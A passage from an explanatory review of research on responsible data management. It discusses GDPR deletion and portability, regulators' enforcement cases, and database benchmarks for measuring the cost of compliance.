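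Sun and colleagues tried the program on 36 million posts (33 gigabytes) from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Deletion took about 24 minutes whether they removed one document or 1,000, with nearly all of that time split evenly between restoring the backup and making the new one. Emptying the caches cut the number of searches per second to 50–60% of normal, but speed recovered within 6 to 8 seconds. They recommend collecting deletion requests and running the program at quiet times, such as every night or every week.

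So at least one system did not need a rebuild. The experiment was easier than the engineer's job, though. The team knew every place where Elasticsearch stores data, while the engineer in the paper faces millions of lines of code and terabytes of old data. The team also replaced only one backup. A company with 30 backups of that size would need about 12 hours to replace them one after another. The program also does not trace the data into other systems, such as a sales forecast or a partner's database.

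Two of the regulators' cases are closer to the engineer's fears. In both, the company had used personal data as a key, the value by which a database identifies a record and links it to others. Carrefour, the French supermarket group, told France's data protection authority, the CNIL, that it could not delete a customer's email address because the address was the key to one of its databases. The CNIL's *Délibération de la formation restreinte n° SAN-2020-008 du 18 novembre 2020* (2020) calls this a purely practical choice that did not excuse the company, which should have organised its database to honour the request.

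The Danish taxi company Taxa 4x35 deleted customers' names after two years but kept their phone numbers for five. According to EDPB's *The Danish Data Protection Agency proposes a DKK 1,2 million fine* (2019), the numbers still linked 8,873,333 taxi trips, including addresses, to the people who had taken them. The company's booking system used the phone number as its key. Horten, a law firm, reports in *Recommended GDPR fine of DKK 1 2 mill to Danish taxi company* that the regulator said Taxa could not keep data three years too long merely because its system made compliance difficult. Another law firm, Härting, adds that Taxa could have avoided using the number as a key, and that it had not documented how it would keep deleted data from returning when a backup was restored. In 2023 a Danish court reduced the proposed fine of 1.2 million kroner to 100,000, and the case went to appeal.

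Carrefour received the investigator's report in January 2020 and had changed its databases by the hearing that September, so the CNIL saw no need for an order. Sun and colleagues are therefore not quite right that regulators ordered both companies to redesign their databases. The €2.25 million fine covered many breaches, including cookies and data kept too long, and was not mainly about the key. The erasure failures concerned only four people.

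Carrefour's experience is evidence against the imagined engineer's view. The company had tens of millions of customers in its databases and replaced the key in about eight months without starting from scratch, although the CNIL notes that it spent considerable sums on complying with the law as a whole. Giving each customer a meaningless number from the beginning would have been far cheaper. Early design saves money and trouble, as Abiteboul said in his 2020 lecture, but these cases do not show that later changes are impossible.

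Courts have not accepted a system's age as an excuse either. In September 2025 a Danish high court fined the furniture company ILVA 1.5 million kroner for keeping the data of about 350,000 customers too long. An inspection in 2018 had found that an older IT system had no deadlines or other procedures for deleting data, according to the law firm Littler's *The Danish High Court increases GDPR fine to DKK 1.5 million* (2025).

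### What regulators have penalised

Most companies that break the rules on erasure fail well before the stage of deleting data from backups. Sun and colleagues collected 4,206 enforcement decisions from the GDPR's first five years and studied the 205 that cite the right to erasure. One author classified the reasons for each decision, and the other two checked a random tenth of the classifications.

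Of these decisions, 49% cite failures in dealing with the person who made the request. In 54 cases the company never answered, and in 25 it took more than a month to answer. Other companies made requests needlessly hard. Groupon, for example, demanded a national identity document that customers had not needed to open an account. Another 37% of the decisions cite failures in deciding whether to erase, mostly because the company misjudged the exceptions in the GDPR or other laws.

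The problems that interest Abiteboul and Stoyanovich are much rarer, so answering email would help a company avoid penalties more than redesigning its database would. Missing or faulty deletion functions account for 15 cases, failure to pass a deletion on to other systems for five, and database constraints for three.

But the figures probably understate the technical failures. Sun and colleagues point out that failures in dealing with people are easier to catch and affect people immediately. A customer who gets no reply can complain the next month, while one whose data survives in a backup may never find out. Missing deletion functions became more prominent in the GDPR's sixth year, which brought 40 more decisions.

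In the EDPB's survey, authorities asked companies directly about their practices, and half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for backups and waited for new ones to overwrite the old. Several authorities also found controllers that claimed to anonymize data instead of deleting it, but only masked part of it or replaced names with codes.

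Most of the controllers surveyed had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, which may explain why many organisations have not invested in deep deletion. For a small town hall, having an employee search each system by hand may work better than new software, provided someone has listed where the data is.

### Taking data to another service

Data portability lets people leave a service without losing their history. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich add that it lets people learn what a company knows about them and combine applications from different companies.

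Abiteboul and Stoyanovich distinguish three classes of personal data: data a user volunteers, such as the photos she uploads; data the service observes, such as when she wakes up; and data the service infers, such as where she lives. They leave open whether the right to data portability covers all three. Europe's data protection authorities had already said in 2017 guidelines that it covers volunteered and observed data but not inferred data. A user of a music service can therefore take her playlists and listening history to a rival, but not the profile of her tastes that the service computed. The rival can compute its own profile from the history.

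The GDPR requires services to export personal data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich also want the format to be stable, because a rival's import program may stop working whenever the format changes. If one photo service sorts pictures into albums and the receiving service uses only labels, someone has to decide how to translate albums into labels, and some information may be lost. This is even harder for a personal system that combines photos with messages, bank statements and health records. The GDPR does not oblige the new service to make its system compatible, and the old service has to send data directly only where this is technically feasible.

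In 2018 Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Facebook worked together on the Data Transfer Project to build open-source software for moving personal data between services. Each company writes an adapter that translates its own format to and from a common one. Ten services need ten adapters, instead of the 90 programs it would take to translate directly between every pair in both directions. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich praise the project but doubt that companies will work hard to help their customers leave, and conclude that regulators must make portability and interoperability compulsory.

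The project produced working tools. Apple joined in 2019, and Facebook began to let users send photos directly to Google Photos that year. Apple added transfers from iCloud to Google Photos in 2021, and the reverse followed in 2024. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit backed by Apple, Google and Meta, now runs the work. But it took companies years to connect even a few large photo services. A photo library is also easier to move than a network of friends, which is often what keeps people on a social network.

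EU law has since moved in the direction that Abiteboul and Stoyanovich wanted. The Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to provide free and effective portability since March 2024. The Act expressly covers data that users generate through their activity, and it requires continuous, real-time access. A user can now authorise a rival service to receive new data as it arrives, whereas under the GDPR she might wait a month for a file that is already out of date.

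The same law covers an example from the paper, a WhatsApp call to a user of Skype, which closed in May 2025. WhatsApp has to exchange text messages with rival services that ask for it, and from September 2027 it will have to connect calls too. In November 2025 its owner, Meta, announced connections with two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket.

The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, extends the idea to connected products such as cars and tractors. A farmer can have the manufacturer send a tractor's data to an independent repair shop, but not to a company that the Digital Markets Act classes as a gatekeeper, such as Google. The Data Act excludes inferred data, as the GDPR guidelines do. It also requires cloud providers to help customers switch, and from January 2027 it bans switching fees. Manufacturers must design connected products that go on sale after 12 September 2026 so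 that users can easily access the data by default.

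## How database researchers received the paper

In August 2018, a few months before Abiteboul and Stoyanovich submitted their paper, Stoyanovich brought the subject to VLDB, a leading database conference. *Panel* (Stoyanovich, Howe and colleagues, 2018) asked whether fairness, accountability and transparency raise real database problems or are "soft topics" best left to policy, and whether working on them would "dilute our core competency" in data technology. These topics were already popular elsewhere, and a conference devoted to them that year had 525 paid registrations and almost 400 people on the waiting list.

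The panel was to debate three questions for 25 minutes each: whether transparency is achievable, which definition of fairness is right, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Two panellists would argue sides assigned in advance, and the audience would vote for a winner. The doubts may therefore not have been the panellists' own, and the announcement doesn't show how many database researchers shared them. But the organisers presumably expected the audience to find them plausible.

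Abiteboul and Stoyanovich open their discussion of fairness with three sentences from the panel announcement, ending in "Why is this a data problem?" They answer that bias often enters while people clean, combine and query data. They also point to existing database research that can help. Data profiling, which summarises a dataset's contents, can help with transparency, provenance with deletion, and data integration with portability. This answers the worry about core competence well, because it asks researchers to extend their existing expertise.

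### What the authors did next

Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish (2020) answered the panel's doubts more fully in *Responsible Data Management*, which appeared in VLDB's proceedings. They give three reasons why database researchers should play a central role. A database is a natural central place to enforce rules. The field combines theory with system-building, so it can study which legal and efficiency requirements are compatible. Its practical approach also suits developing standards for audits and disclosure. The first reason is the strongest, but analysts often copy data out of the database and prepare it in their own programs, where the database's rules no longer apply.

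They cite the 2019 paper once, when asking whether policy can put the principles of responsible use into practice. Their main example is hiring, and half of the article covers ideas from law, philosophy and social science. They also switch to the version of statistical parity that compares successful candidates with the people who enter the selection, not with the whole population. This version would miss any bias in the query, the problem the 2019 example illustrated.

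Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish also give a small example of the trade-offs that systems should show, according to the 2019 paper. An employer has four jobs and 12 scored candidates, and wants two men, two women and at least one person from each of three racial groups. The selection with the highest total score, 373, includes the two best White men but passes over the best Black and Asian candidates. Another selection scores 372 and includes the best man, the best woman and one of the two best Black candidates. The employer can see that spreading the unfairness more evenly lowers the total score by one point.

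Abiteboul rejoined the group for a 2022 article of the same name in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists in all fields. Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and colleagues (2022) call the GDPR the most significant technology regulation to date and refer readers to the 2019 paper for details. They repeat much of its passage on erasure almost word for word, including the demand that deletion be "permanent and deep".

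They now discuss machine unlearning, which the 2019 paper had overlooked, and object that its methods don't account for practical problems such as the cost of putting a retrained model back into service. They cite Recital 75 to support the view that the GDPR covers models trained on personal data. This is weak support, because recitals explain the law without creating duties, and this one lists the risks of processing data and doesn't mention erasure.

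The imagined engineer who would have to rebuild everything doesn't reappear in either article, and neither uses the phrase "responsibility by design". Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and colleagues still want designers to think about responsibility early, but they add that it continues after a system goes into use. Both articles say that nobody can fully automate responsibility, and that a person always remains accountable for a system's decisions, who may be a decision-maker, a regulator, a business leader or a software developer. This only partly answers the panel's third question, because the articles don't say whether to blame the developer of a data-cleaning program for its mistakes or the analyst who relied on it.

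The 2022 article gives a better example than the 2019 paper of bias that arises before the algorithm runs. Ann, an imaginary data scientist, builds a program that matches people with jobs. Older applicants often leave "years of experience" blank because they fear age discrimination. Ann's software fills each gap with the most common value, which is too low for them, and the program then matches them with badly paid jobs. A tool called mlinspect, which Stoyanovich helped develop, can help find such errors by tracing how each step of data preparation changes the make-up of the data. It works on analysts' own programs, so it covers some of the work done outside the database.

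Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and colleagues also propose a definition of an automated decision system, which New York's task force had failed to agree on. Such a system processes data about people, helps make decisions that matter to their lives, combines human and automated decisions, and aims at efficiency and, where relevant, fair access to opportunity. A calculator doesn't qualify because it has no particular context of use.

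Both articles leave out neutrality and portability, probably because they concentrate on decisions about people, while neutrality is about how networks and platforms treat services. Platform neutrality would still have fitted, because both articles discuss how people favour whatever a ranking puts first. This is also why a hotel loses bookings when a booking site moves it to page three.

### Citations by other researchers

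Database researchers had done little work on bias by the end of 2020. A survey published in 2021 covered the main database journals and conferences up to December 2020 and found 34 works on bias in decision systems, of which only 17 were full papers. Fields such as machine learning and data mining had produced hundreds.

Abiteboul and Stoyanovich's 2019 paper offered open problems, and the survey cites it for two of them. The first is what the right to be forgotten means in every layer of a database, including for records connected to the deleted person. The second is transparency, where data profiling could show people more about the data behind a decision.

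The paper's influence is hard to separate from that of its authors' other work, such as the 2016 text that Catania and colleagues credit. Some later citations also come from the authors or their collaborators. For example, Makovska, Stoyanovich and colleagues cited the paper in 2026 when discussing why deletion is difficult.

### Measuring the cost of compliance

Other database researchers began to turn the GDPR into technical requirements at about the same time. In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Impact of GDPR on Database Systems* (2020), Shastri, Banakar and colleagues call their study one of the first of its kind. There is no sign that Abiteboul and Stoyanovich's paper inspired it, since none of its 48 references is to them and an early version of the study had appeared at a workshop in 2019. The 2022 article does cite Shastri and colleagues, for the view that GDPR compliance is a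 key challenge for the field.

Shastri and colleagues, whose team included a legal scholar, found that 31 of the GDPR's 99 articles affect how systems store data. They worked out what a database has to record about each item of personal data. For a phone number, this includes whose it is, where it came from, who else has received it, what the company may use it for, any objections to that use, and when to delete it. The database also has to log each time someone reads or changes the number. In their standard test, a 10-byte item of personal data comes with 25 bytes of such information.

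They then built GDPRbench, a set of tests that imitate requests from customers, regulators, controllers and the companies that process data for them. For example, a customer might ask for all her data, or a regulator might ask for the log of who had read it. The tests measure whether a database answers correctly, how long it takes and how much storage it uses.

The team adapted three existing databases to a strict reading of the GDPR. The work took about two person-months, including preliminary tests. The team changed only 120 lines of code in Redis, which keeps its data in memory, and wrote about 30 lines of scripts for PostgreSQL. But on ordinary tasks Redis became five times slower and PostgreSQL twice as slow. The third database, a commercial product, became two to three times slower. Logging caused the most slowdown, because the database has to write a log entry every time a program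 reads a record.

Deletion in Redis shows why some of the changes were necessary. Redis looks for expired records by checking small random samples. In a database of 128,000 records, it took nearly three hours to remove the roughly 25,000 that had expired. After the team made it check every record with an expiry date, it removed expired records in less than a second, even in a database of a million records. The change reduced Redis's speed by about 20%.

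These results provide some of the figures on engineering effort and speed that the 2019 paper lacks. Engineers could add many GDPR functions to finished databases quickly, but the databases then ran much more slowly. Encryption and logging take time in any system, and the experiment can't show how much early design would have helped, because the team did not optimise its changes or compare them with a database built for the GDPR from the start.

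Shastri and colleagues also leave out the hardest part of deep deletion. They assume that the GDPR does not apply to derived data, the results a company computes from personal data. This is wrong whenever the result still concerns an identifiable person. A credit score, for example, is derived from someone's payment history but is also personal data. A database could therefore do well on GDPRbench while the company kept a score based on records it had erased.

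### Defining what a system must guarantee

Shastri and colleagues had to choose a strict reading because the GDPR leaves many technical details open. They wanted deletion to begin within seconds of a request, while Google's cloud service allowed itself up to 180 days. In 2024 Chakraborty, Elvy and colleagues, in *Data-CASE*, proposed a way to make such choices explicit. They build on GDPRbench and do not cite Abiteboul and Stoyanovich. Their team, which also included a legal scholar, distinguishes four meanings of erasure and matches them with commands in PostgreSQL:

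| Meaning | What it requires | PostgreSQL commands |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibly inaccessible | The person can't read the data, but the company can | Add a marker to the record |
| Deleted | The data and all its copies are physically gone | DELETE and VACUUM |
| Strongly deleted | Dependent data that identifies the person is gone too | DELETE and VACUUM FULL |
| Permanently deleted | The storage drive has also undergone special cleaning | None |

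A company first chooses one of these meanings. It can then state its duty as an invariant, a condition that must always hold. In simplified form, the invariant for erasure is:

for every item X, there is a deadline d, and the last action on X is erase(X) at some time t ≤ d.

If a shop has to erase an address by 1 June, its records must show that it did so by then and that nobody used the address afterwards. An auditor can check both in the shop's log if the log is complete and the shop has said which kind of erasure it means.

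The definition of deletion affects a database's performance, and the more thorough kind can be faster. Chakraborty and colleagues ran a test in which a fifth of the operations were deletions and the rest were reads. PostgreSQL finished sooner when it physically removed deleted records than when it only marked them as deleted, because the clean-up sped up the other operations. They also compared three complete versions of GDPR compliance, which differed in their rules for access, logging, encryption and deletion. For the same 7 megabytes of personal data, the least strict version needed 21 megabytes of storage and the strictest needed 120.

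Strong deletion comes closest to what Abiteboul and Stoyanovich call deep deletion, but the commands in the table do not achieve it. VACUUM FULL rewrites a database table without its deleted records but does not search for data computed from them. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how completely or correctly their model captures the law.

Both teams' work suggests a serious objection to the 2019 paper, although neither team criticises it. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich list challenges without defining what a compliant system must guarantee. For example, they leave open whether deletion should extend to backups. But their stated goal is to bring the new rules to the attention of database researchers and underscore the technical challenges, which a nine-page paper can do without solving the problems it lists.

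This defence works less well for their main thesis, that responsibility is a system requirement. Engineers must be able to tell whether a system meets a requirement. If a company erases a customer's address but keeps it in a backup for another 30 days, a tester can't tell from the words "permanent and deep" whether the system has failed or just hasn't finished.
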